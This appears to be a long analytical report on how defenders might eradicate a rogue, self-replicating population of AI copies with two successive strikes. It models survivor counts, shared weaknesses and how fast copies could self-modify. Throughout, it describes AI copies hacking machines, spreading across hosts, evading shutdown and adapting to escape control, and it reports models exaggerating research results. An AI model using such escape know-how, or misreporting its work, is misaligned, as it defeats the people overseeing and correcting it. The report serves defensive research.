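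A population can shrink because of congestion, where too many copies get in one another's way. In one version of this case, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow, while smaller and larger ones shrink. A first strike that cut a shrinking population of 10,000 copies to 1,000 would then make it grow, while a strike that left 100 would let it keep shrinking toward extinction. Congestion this severe seems unlikely among capable agents, since they could leave some copies idle or divide into independent groups.

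### Losses in a smaller group

The model's assumption of a constant risk of removal would probably fail in a very large population, and it is also doubtful after a strike. A hundred copies would attract less attention than 10,000, and a disproportionate number of them would be hard to find, because the strike would tend to remove those that were easier to find.

In the 463-copy example, reducing losses by 25% lowers break-even from 20% to 15% and the critical size to about 82. The 100 survivors would then grow in number, even though they were no better at hacking than before. So the strike could cut the population below the old critical size while leaving copies whose critical size is lower.

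Each copy's risk of loss could instead rise if defenders had more people and attention for each remaining copy. Without evidence on which effect is stronger, a low survivor count alone doesn't show that a population is below its critical size.

### When one copy can grow alone

The most serious challenge to the threshold argument is that a capable copy might not need help. If its own attempts succeed often enough for additions to exceed losses, the equation for copies working alone applies. The population then has no critical size, and any number of survivors can regrow unless they are unlucky early on.

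*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* shows why it is plausible that a small group of survivors could grow. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip, and each complete copy carried everything it needed to run. It succeeded in 33% of attempts. If each success added one copy, a population would grow on average as long as fewer than a third of its copies were lost in the time each took to make one attempt. But nobody was trying to remove the copies, so the experiment doesn't show how many would be lost in practice. In a chain of copies of a larger model, later copies also succeeded less often than the first, at rates of 9% and 6% compared with 19%.

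The way a rogue population began would give defenders a clue about whether a small group of survivors would keep shrinking. If the population had grown to 10,000 from a handful of escaped copies, a handful was probably enough for growth under the conditions at the time. A hundred survivors could then repeat that growth unless the strike had changed those conditions. If a company had started all 10,000 copies for a legitimate project and they had then gone rogue together, their history would give no evidence that a small group could grow. A large deployment that goes wrong is therefore a more promising target for extinction therapy than a population that grew from a few copies.

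### How a strike can raise the threshold

Defenders can change the critical size as well as the number of survivors. The break-even success rate is μ/κ, so it rises if more copies drop out or each success adds fewer copies. Hosting companies could raise μ by checking customers more often, and defenders could lower κ by making hardware harder to obtain. If κ fell to μ or below, the population couldn't grow even if every attempt succeeded.

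In the original example, raising losses by 10% increases the critical size from 463 to about 955. For the more capable copies, the critical size rises from 90 to about 186, so a group of 100 survivors would shrink instead of regrowing. In the original example, raising losses by about 41% would be enough to make the full population of 10,000 copies shrink without a first strike, and doubling them would raise the critical size to about 1.7 million.

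In ecological models, too, higher mortality can make a small population more likely to keep shrinking. *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* gives a formula for ragweed, an invasive plant. If each plant produces ten offspring, the formula implies that raising the share of plants that die from 50% to 80% makes the critical density ten times higher. *Seasonal reproduction leads to population collapse and an Allee effect* presents a model of seasonal breeding in which higher mortality itself creates an Allee effect.

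Separating the survivors could also work. If the 100 more capable copies were split evenly between two servers that couldn't communicate, each group of 50 would be below the critical size of 90, and both would shrink. Defenders might be able to find and close the channels the copies use to communicate, which would be far less destructive than shutting down the internet. Separation wouldn't stop copies that can multiply without help from others.

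Extra losses raise the critical size only while defenders keep causing them. With the 10% increase, the more capable survivors would fall from 100 to below 90 in about six intervals. The group would then be below even its normal critical size, so defenders could in theory stop adding losses. But it would be so close to that size that a single successful attempt could put it back above, so defenders would be safer continuing until far fewer copies remained. If each copy can grow alone, they would have to continue until the last one stopped.

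## How alike the surviving copies would be

Doctors who use extinction therapy count on the first treatment to leave survivors that are alike. Copies of one AI model are already alike, so a rogue population could meet this condition even if the first strike did not make it more uniform.

### A population that starts out uniform

Copying a file reproduces it exactly, and ordinary software can confirm that nothing has changed. Ten thousand copies of one model therefore have the same weights, and so do any 100 that survive.

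A tumour also starts from a single cell, but it becomes more varied as it grows. Reaching a million cells takes about a million divisions, each of which can introduce a mutation. If 25 in every million divisions produce a certain kind of resistance, that resistance will have arisen about 25 separate times before any treatment. Clonal animals diversify too. Marbled crayfish all descend from one very recent ancestor, yet *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* reports systematic genetic differences between populations in different places.

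Copies of a model have the same weights unless someone retrains one or stores its weights at lower precision to fit them on cheaper hardware. Lowering the precision changes the weights slightly.

A first strike therefore can't make the weights more uniform than they already are, and the weights can't explain which copies survived. The survivors must have been lucky or different in some other way, like the copies on hacked machines in the earlier example of 200 servers.

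This weakens one argument for striking in two stages. If defenders knew of a flaw in the weights that would stop every copy, they could exploit it immediately, and an earlier strike would only reduce the number of copies they had to reach. Two stages are more useful when copies differ in their hosts, passwords and software, as they can from the start.

### What can differ between copies

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) recommend comparing AI agents by their complete configuration, which means the model together with its instructions, memory, tools, surrounding code and past interactions. For a rogue population, the comparison also has to include each copy's passwords and access keys, the machine it runs on, and that machine's location. A difference in any of these could protect copies from some strikes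 but not others.

| What differs | A strike it might defeat | A strike it wouldn't help against |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exploiting a flaw in one model | Closing a hosting account |
| Scaffold | Blocking a tool or channel that only some copies use | Seizing the hardware |
| Memory | Setting a decoy that some copies have learned to avoid | Cutting the power |
| Credentials | Cancelling one set of stolen passwords | Exploiting a flaw in the model |
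| Host | Asking one company to shut down its customers' machines | Cancelling a password that every copy needs |
| Location | A raid or court order in one country | Exploiting a flaw in the model |

Memory is part of the scaffold, but it has its own row because each copy records its own work, so the copies' memories diverge without anyone intending it.

Ecologists use the term "response diversity" for variation in how members that do the same job respond to a disturbance. It can be low even in a population that looks varied. A hundred copies might have different instructions, memories and passwords but all rent machines from one company, which could switch them all off. Another hundred might have identical weights and scaffolds but run in 20 countries, which would make it harder for police to seize all their machines.

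The same mismatch occurs in nature. *Increased Adaptive Variation Despite Reduced Overall Genetic Diversity* describes an invasive species that had lost genetic diversity overall but gained variation that helps it adapt. A general measure of diversity would have made the species look less adaptable than it was.

Defenders would do best to aim the second strike at something the survivors have in common. The copies almost certainly share the same weights. To attack those, however, defenders would need a flaw that stops the model from working and a way to exploit it in every copy, and they might have neither. A shared host or password would be easier to attack, but defenders would first have to find out that the survivors have one.

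### How likeness changes the odds

Suppose each of the 100 survivors in the invented case has a 5% chance of withstanding the second strike, instead of the 1% assumed earlier. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them stop is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%. If they either all withstand the strike or all stop, that probability is 95%, and there is a 5% chance that all 100 remain. The average number of copies left is five either way.

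Real survivors would probably fall between these extremes. If they formed ten groups of ten, each relying on a different hosting company, and the copies in each group survived or were eliminated together, the chance of eliminating them all would be 60%. With 50 copies on each of two servers, it would be 90%. The chance depends on the number of independent groups, as it does for stored files in shared accounts.

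Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a general formula for partly shared behaviour, which they apply to AI traders in a simulated financial market. If N agents each have variance σ² and the average correlation between any two is ρ, then:

variance of their average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the group grows, because independent differences cancel out, while the second doesn't depend on the number of agents. For 100 survivors that each have a 5% chance of withstanding the strike, σ² is 0.0475. The number that withstand it averages five whatever ρ is, but typically varies by about two copies when ρ is 0 and by about 15 when ρ is 0.5. Since the number can't fall below zero, a wider spread around the same average means that more attempts leave no survivors and a few leave many.

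Even if the copies share most of their chance of survival, at least one may well survive. Suppose there is a 4% chance that some common feature lets the whole group withstand the strike, and that otherwise each copy has a slightly over 1% chance of escaping independently. Each copy then has a 5% overall chance of survival, four fifths of it shared, but the probability of eliminating all 100 is only about 34%, because a hundred small independent chances add up to a large one. To be likely to eliminate every copy, defenders would need the copies to be alike in nearly everything that could save them.

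Even identical copies don't always fail together. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can respond differently to the same input. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to make AI agents take harmful actions. Attacks that had worked on a model often failed when repeated on the same model. If the 5% chance comes from this kind of randomness, 100 identical copies face 100 independent risks, and the chance of stopping them all is back to 0.6%. The copies are bound to survive or fail together only when the uncertainty is about something they share, such as whether the model has a particular flaw.

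If chance decides separately whether each copy survives, repeating the strike works well. The probability of having stopped all 100 copies rises to 78% after two rounds and 99% after three, provided the copies don't multiply or change in between. If the strike depends on a shared flaw and that flaw doesn't exist, repeating it achieves nothing and defenders need a different kind of strike.

If the surviving copies were alike, defenders who captured one could also test the second strike on it in isolation and learn whether the others had the same flaw in their weights. A doctor can't learn as much from one cancer cell, because the next may be different. The test wouldn't show differences in the copies' hosts or passwords, though, and these may be what saved the survivors the first time.

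### Populations drawn from several models

A rogue population might come to include more than one model without anyone planning it. In the self-replication experiments of May 2026, agents that couldn't reach their own weights installed an open-weight model instead.

Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 copies run model A and 100 run model B, and the first strike destroys every copy of A by exploiting a flaw that B lacks. The 100 survivors are uniform, but what defenders know about A may no longer help them. How much of it still applies depends on how similar the two models are.

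The simplest way to measure how alike models are is to compare what they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

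These figures are high partly because all the answers were to the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20–32% of answer pairs expressing quite different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the original study had no human answers for comparison.

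*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity of answers from models and from people. Across 23 open-weight models and 13 languages, average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people. Replacing one model with several therefore added about half as much variety as replacing it with a group of people would. The exception was Basque, in which people gave more similar answers than different models did.

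Models that write alike don't necessarily make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. The average was 0.141 for the pairs whose writing was closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. Shared mistakes were more closely related to similarity in the patterns that a file-compression program can detect, with the score falling from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would explain.

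### Shared mistakes

Other studies have found larger overlaps in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, while the usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3.

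A mixed population of survivors could be hard to eliminate even if most of its members share the same weaknesses, because a second strike fails if even one kind of survivor can withstand it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, but for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer.

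Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that closely resembles the calculation for the 100 survivors. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the models had judged independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. If every employer had used the same model, 75% would have received none. In the simulation, about 20% received none, which is roughly what five or six independent employers would produce. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so some of the agreement between models may not have been error.

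As a rough illustration, suppose that the 100 survivors were five copies each of 20 models, and that either all copies of a model would be eliminated or none would. If the models were independent, the chance of eliminating all 100 survivors would be 36%. If the 20 models behaved like five or six independent ones, it would be about 75%. But models that make similar judgments about job applicants may not be stopped by the same things, so the true figure could be much lower.

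Models may behave more alike as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Ross and colleagues found that the more capable of their seven models behaved more alike as traders. Kim and colleagues also found slightly more agreement between models from the same company. Ross and colleagues found no clear effect of sharing a company, but with only 21 pairs of models, they could easily have missed a small effect.

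Some of this correlation may come from the questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the correlation can shrink or even reverse once researchers account for differences in question difficulty. Two models can both fail a hard question without having anything unusual in common. This would matter less to defenders than to researchers, since a strike that is hard for any model to withstand would stop them all, whether or not they were alike. But it would affect planning, because success against one model would be weaker evidence of success against the next. A strike of moderate strength might happen to stop one but not the other.

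Changing the software around a model doesn't reliably remove shared weaknesses either. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language to write the same program, and 48 of the results were good enough to test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, but 27 of the 48 never failed.

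### Weaknesses that carry over between models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even models that companies developed separately may share vulnerabilities. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in contests where people tried to make AI agents break their rules, models from the same family or developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

Whether an attack that works on one model family also works on another depends heavily on which family it worked on first. Dziemian and colleagues collected 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their contest. These worked on the other models at rates of 44–81%. But none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a more vulnerable model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Defenders facing several models would therefore learn more from a test on the most robust one. A strike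 that had only worked on a vulnerable model might leave copies of the most robust model running.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, estimated how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. For a group of eight, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after the models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on text from Claude Opus 4.6. For a group of six models, it went from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

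Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a mixed population might share more weaknesses than its number of models suggests. Even so, these averages are all above one. Against several models, three or four follow-up strikes might be needed instead of one, and each extra strike is another chance to miss something.

The attacks in these tests made models say or do harmful things, and none tried to make a copy shut down. Some attackers had more information about their target than defenders would have about a hidden copy. The tests show that models can share weaknesses, but not that a weakness suitable for a second strike exists.

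### Whether uniform populations are weak

Many uniform populations in biology have thrived, though one disease can destroy a field of identical crops. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss organisations that all use the same algorithm to make decisions, and they caution against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture.

The marbled crayfish is the clearest example. It first appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995 and reproduces without mating, so its offspring are genetically uniform. *The marbled crayfish as a paradigm for saltational speciation* compared one part of the genome, the mitochondrial DNA, in animals from a German lake, Madagascar and two laboratory lines. The sequences were identical, whereas those of the species' closest relative differed at 144 points. Despite this uniformity, the crayfish has formed large colonies in diverse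 habitats across Europe, according to *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin*. It reached Madagascar around 2005 and had spread considerably around the capital by 2008, according to *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar*.

Other invasive species have also spread with little genetic diversity. *A Spectacular Northeast Pacific Invasion by a Low Genetic Diversity Parasite* mentions a brown seaweed that has spread around the world with almost no genetic variation over most of its new range. A few founders carry little diversity and should adapt poorly, yet some of their descendants take over large areas. Biologists call this the genetic paradox of invasion. *Surviving the Squeeze*, a study of wall lizards in Ohio, notes that it is still unclear how many successful invasions fit this description.

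Judging only from successful invaders could be misleading. According to *Genetic diversity of a successful colonizer*, only 2–3% of introduced species become invasive, and loss of genetic variation may be one reason the others don't. Consistent with this, *The Role of Genetic Factors in the Differential Invasion Success* found that, of two cordgrass species in China, the one that failed to spread was less genetically diverse than the one that succeeded. Some invaders multiply rapidly and then collapse, which *No genetic erosion after five generations for Impatiens glandulifera populations* cites as a possible sign that populations with little genetic variation can crash when conditions change.

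*Unravelling the Paradox of Loss of Genetic Variation during Invasion* reports that clonal organisms are more than four times over-represented among invertebrate pests. Looking only at successful populations can't easily explain this, because clonal organisms should be under-represented among them if uniformity were a serious handicap in general. Their advantage may come from reproducing without a mate, which AI copies can also do.

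Similarity might even help a population directly. *Genetic diversity is positively associated with fine-scale momentary abundance* suggests that close relatives in social species may cooperate better, which could help them colonise new places. If copies of one model also worked together more easily than copies of different models, a uniform group of survivors might need fewer members to keep growing. This is speculation, since experiments on teamwork between agents have had mixed results.

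A first strike could also leave survivors that all share the trait that let them survive it. If they all run on well-hidden machines, for example, that similarity helps them because every one of them is hard to find.

Defenders could reply that the crayfish spread through places where it could already live and never faced anything like the second strike, which would deliberately attack a weakness that every copy shares. Hiding a machine doesn't repair a flaw in the model that runs on it. If the original copy had that flaw, every exact copy has it too, and there is no resistant variant to take over. The simulated tumours of Dabi and colleagues almost always died out in that situation.

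This argument holds only if the second strike can reach the hidden machines. It also fails if the original model could already withstand that strike, since every surviving exact copy would have the same ability.

The argument also assumes that copies must be different variants to respond differently. Genetically uniform invaders often cope with new conditions through plasticity, where the same genes produce different traits in different surroundings. AI models are far more flexible. Two copies with identical weights can follow different plans because they have received different information, and one copy can abandon a plan that isn't working. A group of survivors could therefore find a way to avoid the second strike even if it contained no variant that was ready for it.

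## How fast survivors could produce new variants

A cancer cell can't do anything to make a useful mutation more likely. In the two-strike tumour model, resistance to a given drug arises about 2.5 times per million cells per day, so 10,000 cells would produce it about once every 40 days, and 100 cells about once every 11 years. A first strike that kills 99% of the cells therefore cuts the rate at which new resistance arises by 99%.

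A running AI copy may be able to change itself on purpose. It could work out why other copies went offline, write a fix, test it and try again the same afternoon. It could then send any fix that worked to the other copies. How quickly new variants appeared would then depend on how much work the survivors could do and how well they shared it. 100 copies might find protective changes far faster than 100 cells.

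### Random and deliberate change

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares natural selection with deliberate change mathematically. In the model, each member of a lineage chooses between two actions. Only one action succeeds in any generation, and members who choose the other leave no offspring. A lineage whose members all make the same choice eventually dies out, so a lineage does best when its members split between the two. If the first action succeeds 70% of the time, 70% of the members should choose it. When conditions change, the old split no longer fits and the population loses growth. Lo and Zhao calculate how many generations it needs to recover that growth.

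Natural selection alone is the slowest method, because lineages that already have the right split must gradually outnumber the rest, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. If members can learn and pass on what they learn, the population doesn't have to wait for those lineages to spread. It adapts fastest when members also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, provided they learn well enough.

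Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, and for hard problems it approaches a ceiling. If 10,000 copies each tested one variant and pooled the results, a first strike that left 100 copies would only halve the gain in the most favourable case, because the logarithm of 100 is half that of 10,000. This example applies the model beyond its original setting, in which each agent chooses how many variants to test, but it suggests that shrinking a population slows deliberate change much less than random mutation.

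### Ways a copy could change

The possible changes differ greatly in how long they take and what hardware they need. The times below are rough estimates for one attempt.

| Change | Time | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Editing instructions | Seconds to minutes | None |
| Rewriting tools | Minutes to hours | A little, for testing |
| Switching to another downloaded model | Minutes to hours | Enough to run the new model |
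| Fine-tuning | Hours to days | One chip for a small model, many servers for a large one |
| Training a new model | Weeks to months | Thousands of chips for a leading model |

Editing instructions could be as simple as adding a note telling every copy to avoid a certain hosting company. Rewriting tools takes more skill, but agents already do it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem.

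Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, which changes its weights. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes a test in which an agent has ten hours and one H100 chip to improve a model with 1 to 4 billion weights, without starter code or human help. Kimi K3 has at least 700 times as many weights. Eight B300s barely have enough memory to run it, and training takes more, so two surviving servers couldn't fine-tune all of it. They might be able to run a less demanding method that trains a small set of added weights.

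The 100 survivors in the invented case have 16 chips, too few to train a comparable model from scratch. But they could replace all their weights within hours by downloading a different model, if they had hardware that could run it. Survivors therefore have fewer quick remedies for a second strike that exploits a flaw in the weights than for one that closes accounts or blocks a tool.

### A calculation in copy-days

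Suppose that defenders carry out the second strike ten days after the first. The 100 survivors then have 1,000 copy-days in between, where a copy-day is one copy working for one day. Suppose also that none of them can withstand the second strike at the start, that each copy-day has the same small chance u of producing a change that can, and that any such change establishes itself. The expected number of protective changes is then

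E = 100 × 10 × u

and the chance of eradication is exp(−E), as in the tumour model.

At the tumour model's rate of 2.5 in a million, defenders would succeed 99.75% of the time. At a rate of one in a hundred, they would expect ten protective changes and would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. A 95% chance of success requires a rate u below about 5 in 100,000.

The copies might duplicate one another's work, since copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. If 100 copies found protective changes only as fast as five independent ones, the 1,000 copy-days would produce only as many changes as 50 copy-days of independent work.

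| Chance of a protective change per copy-day | Eradication if 100 copies work independently | Eradication if 100 copies are worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 in a million | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 95% | 99.75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | Under 0.01% | 61% |

Duplication helps defenders here, but it also makes the first strike less useful. If 10,000 copies had produced new variants no faster than, say, ten independent ones, shutting down 99% of the copies would have only halved that rate.

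At a rate of one in a hundred, defenders facing independent copies would have to carry out the second strike within about 75 minutes of the first to have a 95% chance of success. If the copies were equivalent to only five independent ones, the defenders would have about a day.

A recent mathematics project gives a sense of how much work a hard problem can take. Lo and Zhao recount that in September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it together for about 88 hours, sharing partial findings and building on the promising ones. That is about 37,000 copy-days of work, which would take 100 copies about a year. A protective change that needed this much work would be no threat within ten days, but most of the changes a rogue copy needs, such as moving to a different host, are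 far easier.

### Agents that edit their own code

Nobody has measured u. Experiments with agents that modify themselves give some idea of how fast they can make useful changes of other kinds.

The best-documented example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), which began with a single coding agent. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and its underlying model's weights stayed fixed. In each round, the system chose an earlier version of the agent, favouring versions with high scores and few working descendants. A separate model read the records of a task that version had failed and proposed one improvement. The agent then wrote the improvement into its own code, and the system tested the result on programming problems. The system archived every version that could still edit code, and later rounds could start from any of them.

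After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were fairly ordinary, and included letting the agent view and replace part of a file instead of the whole file, and having it make several attempts and pick the best.

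The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing probably accounted for most of the cost, because checking one version on 60 problems cost about $350. The run worked on two edits at a time, and each line of work produced about three a day. If every survivor in the invented case worked at that pace, one protective change per hundred copy-days would mean that about one edit in 290 was protective. The tumour's rate would mean about one in 1.1 million, which seems very low for edits an agent makes on purpose. Still, the share of edits that would protect a copy depends on the strike.

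A change that one copy discovers may also help copies of another model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold improved during the SWE-bench run, its score rose from 19% to 59.5%, although that model had not been used in the run. OpenAI's o3-mini gained less, from 23% to 33%. The scaffold developed on Polyglot gave almost no benefit when the model was changed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

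After the edits, only 51.3% of the new versions could still edit code at all. When the researchers removed the archive, so that the agent always built on its latest working version, the final SWE-bench score was 23%, hardly better than at the start. When the agent always built on the best version so far, the score was 39.7%. Some of the most useful lines of descent included versions that scored worse than their parents.

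A rogue population could easily keep its own archive of scaffolds, since a scaffold is mostly text and hundreds of versions would fit on any disk. If defenders seized that disk, the survivors would lose both their spare copies and the older versions they might otherwise have built on.

Other systems lack some of these limits. Zhang and colleagues fixed the rule for choosing which version to modify, but two systems cited in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the modification procedure itself. Another system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores a version partly by how well its descendants perform.

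### Research without a known answer

Improving a scaffold is easier than discovering something new about how to train models. Owen and Bye (2026) tested the harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They gave 3,000 GPU-hours each, but no internet access, to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one. For comparison, they used a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

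GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training but still fell short of its result, so knowing an idea did not make it easy to carry out.

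The 16 chips on the two surviving servers would need almost eight days to supply 3,000 GPU-hours, and the copies could do nothing else in that time. The experiment suggests that survivors would be unlikely to protect themselves with a new training method before a prompt second strike. It is weaker evidence about simpler remedies, many of which are already public.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them. A rogue copy that did this could mislead the other copies as easily as the models misled researchers. If 99 others adopted a remedy that didn't work, they would be no safer and might stop looking for a real one.

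Other tests give a mixed picture. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 five research tasks, with three attempts at each and up to 24 hours on one chip. The agent beat the starting method in only one of 15 attempts, though in that attempt it also beat the human researchers' solution. Even this low success rate would be far too high for defenders if protective changes arose at a similar rate, because they need u to stay below 5 in 100,000.

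Newer models are better at some parts of the job. In *TasteVal* (2026), Sherburn tested 20 models on designing and interpreting experiments, while a separate agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human expert and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores showed no such acceleration.

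If u rose as fast as that efficiency, it would grow 16-fold in a year, and defenders' chance of success would fall from, for example, 95% to about 44%. Nobody knows whether u is rising this fast, but defenders would be unwise to rely on tests of older models. METR has also found that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

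### Better scores and better protection

An agent that doubles its score on a programming test hasn't necessarily become harder to shut down. The Darwin Gödel Machine could tell which edits worked because it had hundreds of problems with known answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology post on two attempts at such research, notes that agents make progress mainly where success is easy to verify.

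Surviving copies could test some protective changes, for example by cancelling one of their own passwords and seeing whether they could still work. But they couldn't test themselves against a flaw in their weights that only the defenders had found, or check whether police had a list of their servers. They would find out only when the second strike came, and if it succeeded, no copy would be left to adapt.

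In a similar case in Lo and Zhao's model, an agent tests its variants against the wrong target, so testing more of them only makes it reach the wrong behaviour faster. Survivors that had seen a first strike on rented servers might put all their effort into moving to hacked ones, and that effort would be wasted if the second strike exploited a flaw in the AI model. Defenders therefore have a good reason to keep the second strike secret and make it as different as possible from the first. Unlike a cancer cell, which can't anticipate a second drug, a capable AI copy might guess what defenders would try next, particularly if they had published their plans.

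General ability could still help the survivors. A copy that is better at programming can probably break into new machines and repair its tools faster, whatever form the second strike takes. The closest thing to direct evidence is the OpenAI agents' message board, which reappeared after a wipe. This suggests agents can undo a defensive measure without going through many generations, but it is a single case on a company's own systems.

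### Evolution outside human control

Some biologists think AI systems may soon evolve in the full Darwinian sense. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where systems reproduce in an open environment and human control weakens. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios, because these have appeared even among very simple digital organisms.

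Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps to escape that control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in this way, and the same argument applies to a first strike that leaves survivors. The biologists add that AI could adapt faster than any organism, because it could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design.

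The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied to the biologists in the same journal, *PNAS*, in July 2026. He agrees that uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous but thinks they exaggerate how close it is. In an earlier essay in Quillette, *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), he argued that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. So far people have controlled it, as they do with dogs. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that present systems have no drive to preserve themselves, and that natural selection might need millions of rounds to produce one.

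Boudry's main objection is to the idea that a rogue population will soon exist, since such a population would already have escaped the control he describes. His point about drives still matters after a first strike. The survivors would have been through one harsh round of selection and perhaps a few doublings, far too little for selection to create an instinct for self-preservation. If the copies had no reason to protect themselves, u could be close to zero however capable they were.

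But even without any such instinct, a copy could have a practical reason to move to a new server, such as an unfinished task or an instruction to keep spreading. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for help with an assigned task. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and suggests using domesticated AI to hunt down any that go feral.

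*Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the benefits people lose when they avoid a technology. Their disagreement is mostly about regulation before any AI has escaped. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls, which is more useful to defenders. The rate of protective changes per copy-day could be one such measure, if researchers found a safe way to estimate it.

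In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) questions whether AI systems that design their successors would necessarily improve. Harris notes that in biology, selection without mutation raises average reproductive success in proportion to how much reproductive success varies within the population. Selection therefore would not raise the average among 100 copies that were alike in every relevant way until a new variant appeared.

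Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree of designs, in which each program designs its successors and no design ever recurs. Reproductive success can then fall indefinitely, as in a single line of programs where each designs a slightly worse one. Harris shows that success approaches the best reachable level if success has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay the same.

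A rogue copy could easily meet the locking condition, because copying a file preserves it exactly. Bad designs would then be unlikely to ruin the population, since the old design would still be available. But the theorem concerns the long run and does not guarantee progress within ten days. The model also assumes that people decide how much computing power each program receives, and it leaves out how AI systems might communicate with each other or adjust to what people do. These simplifications matter a great deal after a strike, when survivors would be taking their own hardware, sharing remedies and responding to the defenders.

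### What could slow the survivors down

The 100 survivors share two servers, and testing new variants takes up hardware they also need for earning money, breaking into machines and hiding. If half the copies did only that other work, the number of copy-days available for the search would fall from 1,000 to 500. If each copy-day of searching had a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of eradication would rise from 37% to 61%.

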